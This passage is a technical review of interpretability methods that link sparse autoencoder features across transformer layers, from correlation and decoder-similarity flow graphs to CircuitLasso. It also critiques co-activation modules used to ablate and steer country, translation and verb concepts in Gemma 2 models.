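Researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, and each SAE numbers its features arbitrarily, so feature 500 at layer 14 has no special relation to feature 500 at layer 13. Yet much of what the residual stream contains at layer 13 is still there at layer 14, so the two SAEs probably have many features in common. Anyone building a graph that spans several layers has to match these shared features, because otherwise ten copies of one feature in ten layers could be mistaken for a module of ten different features. The graph should also show where the model forms a new feature out of earlier ones.

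### Correlation between adjacent layers

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, used activation statistics to look for links between features in adjacent layers. They ran 10 million tokens from The Pile through the 12-layer GPT-2 Small, with an SAE of 24,576 features on the residual stream at the start of each layer. They then compared every feature with every feature in the next layer, more than 6 billion pairs.

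Two of their measures, Pearson correlation and Jaccard similarity, work as they do within one layer. The other two have a direction. If the earlier feature $u$ fires on $n_u$ tokens, the later feature $d$ on $n_d$, and both on $n_{ud}$, then

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_d}, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{n_{ud}}{n_u}.$$

Suppose an "animal" feature fires on 1,000 tokens, and a "sheep" feature in the next layer fires on 50 of those and nowhere else. The necessity is 1, since the sheep feature never fires without the animal feature, but the sufficiency is only 0.05. For all the measures except Pearson correlation, a feature counted as active only if it reached 20% of its highest recorded activation.

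Balcells and colleagues count a feature as passing through to the next layer if its Pearson correlation with some feature there is at least 0.95. A feature with no such match in the next layer disappears, and one with no such match in the previous layer is new. They chose 0.95 by looking at the labels of random pairs and adjusting the threshold until the features in each pair seemed to mean the same thing. One feature for the word "panic" passes from layer 0 to layer 5, with correlations between 0.96 and 0.99 at each step. But more than half of the features appear and disappear at each layer, and this share rises to 80% in the later layers.

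A feature can disappear by this criterion without the model losing the information. For example, it may split into several narrower features, none of which correlates with it at 0.95. The next SAE may also have failed to learn it. To check for this failure, Balcells and colleagues measured how much of the decoder directions of features that had disappeared remained in the next SAE's reconstruction error. They found no sign of these directions, which they take as evidence that the features had split, merged with others or left the residual stream.

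They also searched for features that seem to combine two earlier ones. For example, a layer 2 feature for Estonia has a necessity of at least 0.999 with two layer 1 features, one for the Baltic region and the other for place names, especially Estonia. They compare this to an AND gate. A feature for the word "Life" resembles an OR gate, because it almost always fires when either of two earlier features does.

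Each score tests only half of what defines a gate. High necessity means that the Estonia feature fires only when both earlier features do, but an AND gate must also fire whenever both do. High sufficiency doesn't show whether the "Life" feature also fires when neither earlier feature does. The two earlier features can also be near-duplicates, which leaves little for a gate to combine. This seems likely for a pair that feeds a "currently" feature, since both have labels about current states.

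To find larger groups, Balcells and colleagues used the Leiden and Louvain algorithms, which look for sets of nodes with more edges between them than their individual edge counts would predict. Many of these communities were chains of pass-through features, one per layer. Others branched. For example, a layer 2 feature that fires on "evidence" in law, economics and science leads to a layer 4 feature specific to evidence in court. Not every community was coherent, and one mixed the names "Allen" and "Adams".

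A correlation between features in different layers could arise because the earlier feature influences the later one, which cannot happen between features in the same SAE. Balcells and colleagues tested for this influence by ablating earlier features one at a time, with the SAE's reconstruction error added back. They sampled ten feature pairs per layer at each level of similarity. The average effect on the later feature rose with all four similarity measures, most weakly with Jaccard, but the measures were only weak predictors of the effect. Ablating one feature at a time can also miss real influences, because another feature may be enough to keep the later one active.

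### Comparing decoder vectors

Decoder similarity, the cosine between two decoder vectors, offers a way to look for links between features without running the model on any text. Decoder vectors from different layers are comparable because both SAEs describe the same residual stream. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) expresses the stream as a sum of decoder vectors from all earlier attention and MLP outputs, each scaled by its feature's activation, plus terms the SAEs leave out. A vector added to this sum stays there unless a later layer cancels it, so the next SAE has to reconstruct it too, and the simplest way is to learn a feature with nearly the same direction.

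Suppose the residual stream has three dimensions, and a feature at the end of layer 13 has the decoder vector $(1,0,0)$ and an activation of 3, so it contributes $(3,0,0)$. If layer 14 does not change this contribution, the SAE at the end of layer 14 can represent it with a feature that has the same direction, in which case the two decoder vectors have a cosine similarity of 1.

Now suppose the MLP in layer 14 responds to the feature by adding $(0,0,4)$. The stream then contains $(3,0,4)$, a vector of length 5. If the two parts always occur together, the next SAE may learn one feature for both, with decoder vector $(0.6,0,0.8)$. Its cosine similarity is 0.6 with the old feature and 0.8 with the direction the MLP added. The SAE might instead learn a separate feature for the MLP's contribution, with decoder vector $(0,0,1)$. That feature exists only because of the old one, but the cosine similarity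 between them is 0.

Balcells and colleagues also tried decoder similarity but dropped it after poor early results. They suggest that the model may use directions differently from one layer to the next, and they point out that the score does not depend on the data the model processes. Later work on the Gemma 2 models had more success with it.

### Tracing a feature backwards

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, use decoder similarity to trace where a feature came from. They studied Gemma 2 2B with SAEs of about 16,000 features. For a feature at the output of a layer, they find the most similar decoder vector in each of three other SAEs: at the previous layer's output, at the attention output and at the MLP output. The three highest cosines are $s^{(R)}$, $s^{(A)}$ and $s^{(M)}$, and they interpret the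 scores as follows, with cutoffs for "high" and "low" that depend on the layer:

| $s^{(R)}$, previous layer | $s^{(A)}$ or $s^{(M)}$, within the layer | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Passed through unchanged |
| High | High | Existed before, and attention or the MLP modified it |
| Low | High | Newly formed in this layer |
| Low | Low | Not explained by decoder similarity |

Laptev and colleagues repeat the search from each match in the previous layer, which produces a "flow graph" that runs back to the start of the model. One graph starts from a particle physics feature at layer 24. Most of its predecessors back to about layer 8 also have labels about particle physics. At layer 17, the feature has a cosine similarity of 0.48 with its predecessor in the residual stream and 0.79 with an MLP feature for gauge theories. From that layer on, the labels become more theoretical.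 The researchers conclude that the MLP added this theoretical meaning to an existing feature.

The early part of the chain is less convincing. The layer 7 feature has a similarity of only 0.3 to the previous layer's feature, but 0.82 to an MLP feature about datasets, so it could just as well be new. The chain starts at layer 0 with a feature labeled as being about neglect or care in families. The search never stops by itself, because some feature always has the highest cosine similarity, however low. For some of their steering experiments, Laptev and colleagues cut the graph wherever $s^{(R)}$ fell below 0.5, which would break this chain at layers 7 and 17.

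Laptev and colleagues first tested the links by checking whether matched features fire together. They sampled tokens from web text, children's stories, mathematical text and Python code, and recorded which of each active feature's three matches were also active. High similarity to an MLP feature generally went with that feature being active, and the same held for the other two matches. But the most common outcome was that none of the three matches was active. A feature could also have different active predecessors on different tokens, so a single graph built from the weights cannot describe its origin on every token.

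They then removed a predecessor's contribution from the stream, or from the attention or MLP output, and checked whether the later feature still fired. Removing the best match turned the later feature off much more often than removing a random choice from the five best, so the ranking is informative. When a feature had several active predecessors, turning it off usually required removing all of them, and sometimes even that failed.

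This test gives better evidence that a feature persisted across layers than that it was computed from earlier features. If a predecessor has almost the same direction as the later feature, subtracting it removes the direction that the later feature detects. The test confirms that the direction arrived through the residual stream, but it doesn't identify which earlier features made an MLP write a new direction. The flow graph has no edges from those earlier features either, because it links a newly formed feature only to the MLP output that introduced it.

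### Steering along a flow graph

A chain of linked features is also a candidate module, and Laptev and colleagues tried to steer the model with such chains. To suppress scientific topics, they started with ten physics features, built flow graphs from them and kept the features whose labels stayed relevant. The model then continued the prompt "I think that the biggest problem of contemporary theoretical physics is", and GPT-4o mini rated each continuation for scientific content and coherence.

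Changing the linked features suppressed the topic better than changing only the original ten, and the result depended less on the strength of the intervention. Laptev and colleagues suggest that many small changes disturb the residual stream less than one large change. When they tried to promote topics such as weddings or religion, intervening in all layers up to a given one usually strengthened the topic but could make the text less coherent.

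It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the links. The larger groups contained more features, and the researchers had chosen them partly by their labels. A fairer comparison would use equally large groups chosen by label alone. The suppression result also comes from a single prompt.

The graphs may be more useful for explaining side effects. Other researchers had found that strongly amplifying a "London" feature at layer 12 led the model to write about fashion and design. The flow graph for this feature contains fashion-related features in earlier layers. Laptev and colleagues therefore suggest that the London feature carries some fashion-related meaning, though they knew about the side effect before they built the graph.

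### One-to-one matching

The search for the best match treats each feature separately, so several features may share a predecessor. Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, instead pair off all the features of two SAEs at once. If the SAEs at layers $A$ and $B$ have the same number of features, they look for the one-to-one assignment $\pi$ that minimises

$$\sum_i \left\|d_i^{A} - d_{\pi(i)}^{B}\right\|^2.$$

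The vectors' lengths don't depend on the assignment, so this amounts to maximising the sum of the inner products $d_i^A \cdot d_{\pi(i)}^B$. Suppose feature 1 has cosines of 0.9 and 0.7 with two features in the next layer, and feature 2 has cosines of 0.8 and 0.1 with them. Both are most similar to the first candidate. The one-to-one method matches that candidate to feature 2, since $0.7 + 0.8$ is more than $0.9 + 0.1$, and feature 1 gets its second-best match. The constraint also assigns a match to every feature, including those with no real continuation, and it can't represent a feature that splits in two.

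Balagansky and colleagues correct for scale with a step they call folding. The norm of the residual stream grows from layer to layer, and JumpReLU thresholds tend to grow with it. Folding divides a feature's encoder vector and bias by its threshold $\theta$ and multiplies its decoder vector by $\theta$. With $\theta = 2$, an activation of 6 becomes 3 and the decoder vector doubles, so the SAE's output is the same. The decoder vector's length now reflects the feature's typical scale, and the matching takes this scale into account.

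GPT-4o mini compared the labels of matched features in Gemma 2 2B to test whether they had the same meaning. Folding increased the number of pairs that did. Almost no pairs matched in meaning in the early layers, but the share rose after layer 10. From there, a feature and its match stayed noticeably similar for about five layers. The early failures may be partly an artefact of the SAEs, whose average number of active features per token varies between 59 and 141 in the first five layers. Choosing SAEs with more similar sparsity improved explained variance.

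In another test, Balagansky and colleagues skipped a layer. They computed the features before the layer, assigned each activation to its matching feature after the layer, and decoded the result with the later SAE. After layer 10, this raised the model's prediction error only slightly. But passing on the earlier SAE's reconstruction unchanged, without matching features, worked about as well in the later layers, so the test mostly shows that one layer changes the residual stream little.

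Laptev and colleagues found that, between layers 14 and 15, matching each feature to the one with the most similar decoder vector predicted the later layer's activations better than one-to-one matching did. It also outperformed alternatives built from other SAE weights, including products of encoder and decoder vectors. Folding helped scale the predicted activations but had almost no effect on which features the one-to-one method paired.

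Matched features can also indicate that separate SAEs have learned the same feature more than once. According to *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025), training one SAE per layer takes a lot of compute and often yields redundant features. A crosscoder, a type of SAE that covers several layers at once, can represent a persistent feature just once, so it doesn't need to be matched across layers.

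### Regression from one layer to the next

Correlation and decoder similarity both score two features at a time, while nodewise LASSO also takes the other features into account. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, apply the same idea between layers in a method called CircuitLasso. If $Z_l$ holds the activations of all features at layer $l$, with one column per text, the method solves

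$$\min_A \|Z_{l+1} - A^\top Z_l\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1.$$

The first term is the total squared prediction error. An entry $A_{ij}$ that the penalty leaves nonzero is an edge from feature $i$ in the earlier layer to feature $j$ in the later one. The model's order of computation sets the edge's direction, so the regression doesn't have to infer it from data. A final regression predicts an outcome, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, from the last layer's features.

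Yin and colleagues tested the method on InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose true circuits are known. The nodes here were the models' own components, not SAE features. They compared it with edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters to the output, and with EAP-ig, a more accurate version that averages several gradients. The error is the number of edges that a method wrongly adds or omits. Averaged over 16 synthetic tasks and one realistic task, the results were:

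| Method | Wrong edges per task | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 |
| CircuitLasso, linear | 3.16 | 16.3 |
| CircuitLasso, nonlinear | 2.84 | about 60 |

Yin and colleagues correctly conclude that linear CircuitLasso is about as accurate as the best baseline and three times as fast, but none of the methods is very accurate. The 16 synthetic circuits have 53 edges in total, or about 3.3 each, so a graph with no edges would make about 3.3 errors per circuit. Linear CircuitLasso makes about 2.3 and EAP-ig about 2.2. CircuitLasso misses 1.9 true edges per circuit, more than half of them, but adds few false ones.

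SAE features have no known circuit to compare with. Yin and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2 Small, using 32,768 features per layer and 8,551 sentences that linguists had labeled grammatical or ungrammatical. The graph includes a chain of features for words ending in "-self" that runs from layer 8 to layer 12. One feature in layer 11 responds only to "himself". A layer 9 feature combines the meanings of two layer 8 features.

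One edge leads from a "hunger/thirst" feature at layer 11 to the "-self" feature at layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this a spurious correlation, which they think arises because the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. The method is prone to such errors because it averages each feature's activation over the whole sentence, so it can link features that fire on different words. The regression also has almost four times as many possible predictors as sentences, which makes it hard to separate features that tend to occur together.

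Another test of CircuitLasso removed selected features and edges and measured how well the rest could predict grammaticality. Its circuits did about as well as those of SHIFT, which chooses features by intervention. But the target was the linguists' judgement, and CircuitLasso had fitted the predictor itself, so the result gives little evidence about how GPT-2 chooses its next word.

A practical test of CircuitLasso was removing gender bias from a classifier that predicts people's professions from short biographies. CircuitLasso ranked the features, and the researchers picked out those related to gender and set them to zero. On Gemma 2 2B, accuracy on a balanced test set was 95.1% after retraining the classifier, against 94.2% for SHIFT, and the computation took 72.5 seconds instead of 476.8. The speedup is useful, but the test used features from a single layer, so it didn't depend on links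 between layers.

### Persistence, computation and shared causes

The methods differ most clearly when the model computes something new. In the three-dimensional example, the MLP read $(1,0,0)$ and wrote $(0,0,1)$. Decoder similarity finds no link between features with these two directions, although the first caused the second. Correlation does find one, but it would also find one if some third feature had activated both by separate routes. In simple cases, the evidence looks like this:

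| Relation between the features | Decoder similarity | Correlation | Effect of ablating the earlier feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same direction persists | High | High | The later feature weakens |
| The model turns one direction into another | Can be near zero | High | The later feature weakens |
| A third feature activates both | Can be near zero | High | None |

Using both scores helps filter out pass-through features, and Balcells and colleagues suggest that such a combination might work better than either score alone. Pairs with high correlation and low decoder similarity are then candidates for computation, but distinguishing computation from a shared cause still requires an intervention.

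Regression can remove the effects of some shared causes, but only those the SAE has features for, as is also the case within one layer. Yin and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and warn against reading the edge weights as exact causal effects.

The findings also differ on how persistence changes with depth. In GPT-2 Small, Balcells and colleagues found that fewer features pass through in the later layers. In Gemma 2 2B, Laptev and colleagues found that more do. The share of features whose only active predecessor was in the previous layer's stream began to rise around layer 16, and fewer new features came from the MLP after layer 18. The two studies used different models, SAEs and criteria. When a feature keeps its direction but its activations change, Laptev and colleagues count it as passed through if its match is active on the token, while Balcells and colleagues count it as new once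 the correlation drops below 0.95.

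## Co-activation on single prompts and composable modules

Most of the graphs so far came from large text corpora, and most tests on them ablated one feature at a time. Deng and colleagues (ACL, July 2026) build their graph from a single prompt to Gemma 2 2B, then ablate or exchange whole groups of features, such as those for China and Nigeria.

### From one prompt to a ranked list of groups

The prompt contains three solved examples, for Peru, South Korea and Saudi Arabia, followed by "The capital city of China is". An SAE at each layer re-expresses the residual stream at every token except the special one that opens the text. The method then has five steps:

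1. At each layer, keep every feature that ranks among the five most active at some token.
2. Compute the correlation between every two kept features in adjacent layers, and draw an edge if it exceeds 0.9.
3. Remove every feature with an activation density above 0.01, and then every feature that has no edges left.
4. Split the remaining graph into connected components.
5. Ablate each component separately, and rank the components by how much this changes the model's next-token probabilities.

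A country prompt gives around 70 components. Usually only two or three of them have a large effect on the output.

The correlation in step 2 is Pearson's, taken over the $T$ tokens of the prompt. If $f_{t,i}$ is the activation of feature $i$ on token $t$ and $\bar f_i$ is its average, then

$$\rho_{ij} = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_{t,i}-\bar f_i)(f_{t,j}-\bar f_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_{t,i}-\bar f_i)^2\;\sum_{t=1}^{T}(f_{t,j}-\bar f_j)^2}}.$$

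Two features in the same layer never share an edge, but they can belong to the same component through a common neighbour in the next layer. No edge skips a layer, so if a feature drops out of the top five for just one layer, its group may split in two.

The densities in step 3 come from Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE features with statistics and labels. The 0.01 threshold is also Neuronpedia's standard for calling a feature sparse. Applying it removes a common feature even if that feature fires only on "China" in this prompt. It also separates groups that are connected only through common features. For example, if a feature in layer 5 and another in layer 7 are linked only through a common feature in layer 6, removing the layer 6 feature puts the other two in separate components.

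Step 5 uses the KL divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p(v)$ and $q(v)$ are the probabilities of token $v$ before and after the ablation. The intact model gives "Beijing" a probability of 97%. If an ablation reduced that to 1%, the divergence would be at least 4.3, whether the model now answered "Madrid" or produced gibberish. The ranking therefore identifies groups that matter for the output, but not what they do.

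### What a correlation above 0.9 selects

A prompt of six tokens is enough to show which features the cutoff links. Each row of the table gives the invented activations of two features in adjacent layers:

| Earlier feature | Later feature | Correlation | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1) | 0.94 | Yes |
| (0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 3, 0, 0, 3) | 0.63 | No |
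| (0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 2) | (0, 0, 2, 0, 0, 8) | 0.30 | No |
| (0, 0, 8, 0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0) | −0.20 | No |

In the third row, the averages are 4/3 and 1. The products of the deviations add up to 16, and the squared deviations add up to 53.3 and 12, so the correlation is $16/\sqrt{53.3 \times 12}$, or about 0.63.

Two features that are active only on token 3 always correlate at 1, however strongly each activates. They still get an edge if one of them also activates weakly on another token, but not if that activation is strong. Features that fire on several tokens must also rise and fall in similar proportions to get an edge, which is why the pair in the fourth row doesn't get one. In practice, the cutoff mostly groups features that fire on the same tokens.

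This is why the solved examples are useful. The prompt names four countries, and "China" appears only once. Suppose the prompt has 30 tokens and a general country feature fires equally strongly on one token of each country's name. Its correlation with a feature that fires only on "China" is just under 0.5, which is too low for an edge between them. Without the other three countries, the two features could correlate perfectly.

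High correlations can also easily arise by chance on such a short text. If two unrelated features each fire on one random token out of 30, they have a 1 in 30 chance of firing on the same token, which gives a correlation of 1. With 50 such features in each of two adjacent layers, about 83 of the 2,500 pairs would correlate perfectly. Shuffling the activations, as in the null controls of the forum post *preliminary results on building graphs from saes*, would show how many edges to expect by chance. Deng and colleagues do not use such a control and rely on the ablations to pick out the groups that matter.

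Many of the edges probably also connect a feature to the same feature in the next layer, so a China group that spans many layers may contain just a few distinct features, each repeated many times.

### Identifying the groups

The ranking does not show which high-impact group represents China and which represents capital cities. Deng and colleagues first looked at the feature labels on Neuronpedia, which were often coherent but not reliable enough. Besides the missing label for Spain, some groups for the word "beautiful" included features with labels about Scotland, and some translation groups had labels about programming.

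For the country prompts, they therefore ablated the high-impact groups and chose those whose removal changed the answer in the most interpretable way. These are some of the results for the groups they chose, with the model's probabilities for its top answers:

| Prompt | Intact model | Country group ablated | Relation group ablated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of China | Beijing 97% | Madrid 39%, Warsaw 10% | "the" 12%, China 7%, Beijing 6% |
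| Currency of China | Yuan 80% | Euro 64%, Lira 20% | Yuan 59%, "Ren" 14% |
| Language of Nigeria | English 72% | English 50%, French 31% | Nigeria 40%, English 14% |

The first row is close to what modules would produce. The model still names a capital without its China group, but no longer settles on a city without its capital group. The currency group is less convincing as a module, because "Yuan" remains the top answer without it. English also remains the top answer for Nigeria without the Nigeria group, perhaps because it is a common answer to questions about languages.

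Deng and colleagues also studied two tasks, translating English words and transforming English verbs. No single component represented a word or relation well in these tasks, so they merged several high-impact components that seemed relevant. When they ablated the Spanish group in a prompt for the Spanish word for "love", the model mostly repeated "Love". When they ablated the German group in a prompt for the German word for "red", it mostly repeated the English word, but "rojo" and "rouge" were also among its top five tokens. Ablating the first-letter group changed the model's top answers for "break" from B to K and E. Deng and colleagues conclude that this group represents first letters specifically, and that information about the other letters is elsewhere.

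Most groups were stable across prompts. The China groups from the capital and currency prompts contained exactly the same features, and the language groups from the China and Nigeria prompts differed by only a few edges. This is evidence that the groups aren't specific to one prompt, although the prompts share a similar template and the same three example countries. Deng and colleagues then defined each country's group as the features common to its groups across all three relations, and each relation's group as the features common to its groups across all countries. They did the same for translation. For the verbs, they got better results with the groups specific to each combination of verb and relation.

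### Where the groups lie in the model

Eight of the ten country groups and all the word and verb groups start in the first layer. Some, such as those for China and "love", extend through nearly all the layers, while those for Nigeria and "red" are concentrated in the early and middle ones. Among the relation groups, those for country facts and translation languages are mostly in the last quarter to half of the model, while those for verb transformations are more spread out but still denser in the later layers. Deng and colleagues suggest that the model represents concrete entities early and abstract relations later.

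Another reading is that the two kinds of group are active at different stages of answering. The words "capital" and "China" are both available in the first layer, so the model could represent both there. But the groups with the largest effect on the output favour a certain type of answer, such as city names or German words, and the model may not need to select that type until a later layer.

An earlier version of the study, titled *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Composable Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, covered only country facts. It found that relation-group features in later layers affected the output more. When the later version added other tasks, this trend also held for past tense and first letters, but it reversed for translation languages and capitalisation. Country groups showed no consistent trend in either version.

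Deng and colleagues found a more elaborate structure in a trial with 26 animal species. They asked for each animal's taxonomic class, order and family, which are increasingly specific. A species' group in the class prompt was generally part of its group in the order prompt, which in turn was part of its group in the family prompt. They then clustered the species by the Jaccard similarity of their family groups, which produced a tree that was very accurate for classes but had notable errors for orders and families. They left the trial out of their main results because Gemma 2 2B could not answer all the taxonomy questions and steering worked poorly.

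### Exchanging groups

To test whether the groups control the answer, Deng and colleagues used a new prompt without solved examples, which asks a question such as "What is the capital city of China?" and requests an answer of at most two words. They ablated the group for one concept in the question and amplified the group for a different concept. The steering strength is how far they raised each amplified feature, as a fraction of its highest recorded activation.

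They made three kinds of exchange. Concept steering replaces the country, word or verb, and relation steering replaces what the question asks about it. Composite steering replaces both at once, which requires ablating two groups and amplifying two others. The success rates were:

| Task | Concepts | Relations | Concept steering | Relation steering | Composite steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 10 countries | Capital, currency, language | 96% | 93% | 90% |
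| Word translation | 11 words | Spanish, French, German | 75% | 98% | 64% |
| Verb transformation | 8 verbs | Synonym, antonym, past tense, capitalisation, first letter | 48% | 23% | 19% |

The swaps worked well for country facts in all three cases. When the researchers replaced China with Nigeria in a question about language, the model gave "English" a probability of 71%, and the next candidates included Yoruba and Igbo, which are also spoken in Nigeria. When they replaced the currency group with the capital group in a question about China's currency, the model answered "Beijing" with 97% probability. The second result is good evidence that the model combines separate pieces of information, because favouring city names in general would not single out Beijing. The amplified capital group must have interacted with what the model still represented about China.

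The scoring is somewhat generous. The model generates up to five tokens, and an answer generally counts if it contains any of the accepted words. One composite test steered a question about China's language towards Nigeria's capital. The model's top prediction was Lagos, at 73%, against 23% for Abuja, but its full answer named both cities, which is enough to count as correct. Some country swaps also leave the right answer unchanged, because France, Germany and Spain all use the euro, and the accepted language for Nigeria, the UK and the US is English. The model would have succeeded without any steering in 12 of the 270 concept-steering tests on country facts, although leaving these out would hardly change the 96% success rate.

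Success rates varied widely between concepts. Steering towards "love" or "learn" succeeded in every translation test, but steering towards "fish" or "here" succeeded in only 47%. In composite steering, "love" still reached 100%, while "fish" fell to 10%. Among the verbs, "like" reached 83% and "possess" 6%. Relation steering never succeeded for synonyms, antonyms or the past tense, so its 23% average comes entirely from first letters (81%) and capitalisation (31%).

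Deng and colleagues offer reasons for these zeros. Many words can be a synonym or antonym, so the model can't produce one just by favouring a fixed set of tokens, as it might with Spanish words. A specialised module for the past tense may also be inefficient, because every verb has a past tense. They think attention heads may handle such relations, and cite other researchers who captured antonyms and past tenses with vectors taken from attention heads. But attention heads write to the residual stream, which these SAEs reconstruct, so the SAEs should still pick up the information in some form. It may lie in features that the method discards because they are too weak or too common.

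### What the failures reveal

In most failures on country facts, the model was partly right, usually giving the right type of answer for the wrong country. Some failures in the other tasks are more informative about what the groups contain.

When the researchers removed "fish" and steered towards "here", the model gave the Spanish or German word for "sea". Steering from "fish" to "run" in Spanish produced a word for a river. Evidently, the fish group was an incomplete module that left out some of what the prompt had activated about fish and water, and what remained mixed with the new word.

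Steering towards capitalisation often made the model write a capitalised description of the original task, such as "The Past Tense Of The Word". Deng and colleagues infer that this group mainly represents a style of writing and can't capitalise a particular word. They also suggest that the group for "sink" may represent words that begin with "s" rather than "sink" itself, because the model produced "sought" and "slid" when they steered towards the past tense of "sink".

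In one failed intervention, the prompt asked for the antonym of a verb, and the researchers tried to ablate the antonym relation while steering towards "include" and capitalisation. The model answered "Exclude". The ablation had not removed the antonym relation, so the model applied it to the new verb and capitalised the result. This suggests that the model can combine these functions even when the groups don't isolate them well.

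### Whole groups and single features

If one feature in a group did all the work, there would be little reason to build a graph. Deng and colleagues therefore repeated the country tests with only one feature per group, the one whose ablation changed the output most:

| Steering on country facts | Top feature only | Whole group |
|---|---|---|
| Concept | 83% | 96% |
| Relation | 83% | 93% |
| Composite | 75% | 90% |

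The groups are clearly better, and Deng and colleagues conclude that the model represents concepts across populations of features. But a single feature achieves most of the effect. They also don't report choosing a separate steering strength for the single features, which may need stronger steering than groups do. If so, the comparison underestimates the effect of single features.

The advantage may also come from intervening at many layers. Attention may already have copied information about China to later tokens before the layer of the ablated feature. A group that starts in the first layer and extends through most of the model can block this copying. A fairer comparison would follow the same feature through the layers, for example with the decoder-similarity chains of Laptev and colleagues, and intervene on it in each layer where it appears.

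Neither the main text nor the appendices compare the groups with groups of the same size chosen without co-activation. Such a control could use the sparse features with the largest individual effects, or randomly chosen active sparse features from the same layers. An especially close comparison would use all the sparse features that fire only on the token "China", since the 0.9 cutoff selects for much the same thing. If that set worked as well, the graph would be just one convenient way to list the features.

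Even without this control, the Nigeria group must contain information about Nigeria, because a random group of features would be very unlikely to make the model answer "Abuja". It is still unclear whether co-activation finds this information better than simpler rules do, and whether the boundaries of a group match real boundaries in the model.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a protocol with some of the missing controls. It compares steering with a single feature, a joint set of features, and random directions matched to the joint set. It also varies the steering strength while checking that the text stays coherent. The random directions help separate the effect of the particular features from the effect of any change of that size.

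### Effects on other tasks

Removing a module should also leave unrelated abilities intact. Deng and colleagues ablated the groups from each task and measured the model's accuracy on all three tasks. When they tested the same task the groups came from, they excluded questions that overlapped with the ablated concept and relation.

| Ablated groups | Country facts | Word translation | Verb transformation |
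|---|---|---|---|
| Country facts | 100% | 93% | 100% |
| Word translation | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Verb transformation | 73% | 64% | 63% |

Ablating the groups for countries and translation does little damage to other tasks compared with the intact model, which scores 100% on every task. Deng and colleagues attribute the drop from 100% to 93% to a possible overlap between information about countries and about languages. The intact model's perfect scores suggest that replacing its activations with SAE reconstructions doesn't by itself cause wrong answers.

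However, this test is fairly easy to pass. Setting an inactive feature to zero has no effect, and every feature in these groups fires on at most 1% of tokens in general text, so most features for "love" are probably inactive when the question is about Japan's currency. Almost any group of rare features from an unrelated prompt might pass as well. The verb groups still fail, so they must include features that the model also uses for countries and translation.

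### A larger model and transcoders

Deng and colleagues repeated the country tests on Gemma 2 9B and got similar results, with success rates of 93% for concepts, 97% for relations and 92% for both. The groups were again similar across prompts. These results show that the findings extend to a larger model of the same family, but only for the task that had worked best.

They also tried the method on transcoders for Gemma 2 2B, using the translation task. For some prompts, they could ablate essentially all of the most active transcoder features without changing the answer. They found groups with a causal effect for only 7 of the 11 words. They attribute this partly to information in the transcoders' error, the part of the MLP output that the features do not predict.

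The method needed several changes. The researchers lowered the correlation cutoff to 0.7 and skipped the density cut, which produced very large groups that overlapped considerably. They then kept only the features unique to each language. At the best steering strength they found, swapping one language for another worked in about 27% of cases, compared with 98% with SAEs. The groups did include features that other researchers had identified by hand as controlling the output language.

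The gap may be partly because the two kinds of feature represent different things. Changing an SAE feature edits the residual stream, including what attention and earlier layers have put there. Changing a transcoder feature edits only one MLP's contribution, and the same information can still reach the output by other routes. Feature groups that work well for overwriting the model's state may therefore be less useful for explaining how the model computed that state.

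### How well the groups compose

If two exchanges worked independently, the success rate for making both at once would be roughly the product of their separate rates. For country facts, that product is 0.96 × 0.93, or 89%, close to the observed 90%. For translation, the product is 74%, but the observed rate is only 64%, and it falls to 59% at the strengths that worked best for the separate exchanges. So the country groups combine with little interference, while the word and language groups partly disrupt one another.

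A result in the appendix makes the verb results harder to interpret. Deng and colleagues also tried composite steering with the strength for the target verb set to zero, so that they amplified only the relation group. In translation, leaving out the target word reduced success from 64% to 1%, but with the verbs, success fell only from 19% to 16%. The model was therefore giving correct answers about verbs that neither the question nor an amplified verb group had supplied.

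This is probably because the relation groups for verbs came from prompts about specific verbs. A first-letter group taken from a prompt about "like" could include features for the letter L, in which case amplifying the group would supply the answer directly. Most of the successes in composite verb steering were on first letters. If this explanation is right, those successes are not evidence that a verb module and a relation module combine.

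Success also depends heavily on the steering strength. Deng and colleagues tried 20 values between 0.05 and 1, and for each task they report the success rate of the best value on the same questions used to choose it. For country concepts, success was 87% at a strength of 0.05, 96% at 0.10, 54% at 0.20 and 22% at 0.25. Relation steering on country facts was less sensitive to strength, with at least 60% success at every value from 0.10 upwards. Choosing the strength on a separate set of questions would give a better estimate of how well the method works on new cases.

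Zhou (2026), in *Sparse Visual Thought Circuits in Vision-Language Models*, found a clearer failure of composition in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that processes images and text. Zhou selected sets of SAE features specific to particular tasks. Intervening on one set could modestly improve reasoning accuracy, but intervening on two sets together lowered accuracy and caused large unintended changes in the answers. This happened even when the combined change was no larger in norm, so its size alone doesn't explain the harm. Zhou suggests that the sets share internal pathways. The sets did not come from a co-activation graph, so the result doesn't contradict the country experiments, but it shows that two sets that work separately may fail together.

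Deng and colleagues measure the effects of whole groups and of single features, but not whether the single-feature effects add up to the group's effect. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* compares SAE features with a useful baseline for testing this, in which the same total contribution is divided into random pieces within the same subspace. If the effects of the random pieces added up just as well, additivity would not be evidence that the SAE had found natural units.

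### Choices made by hand

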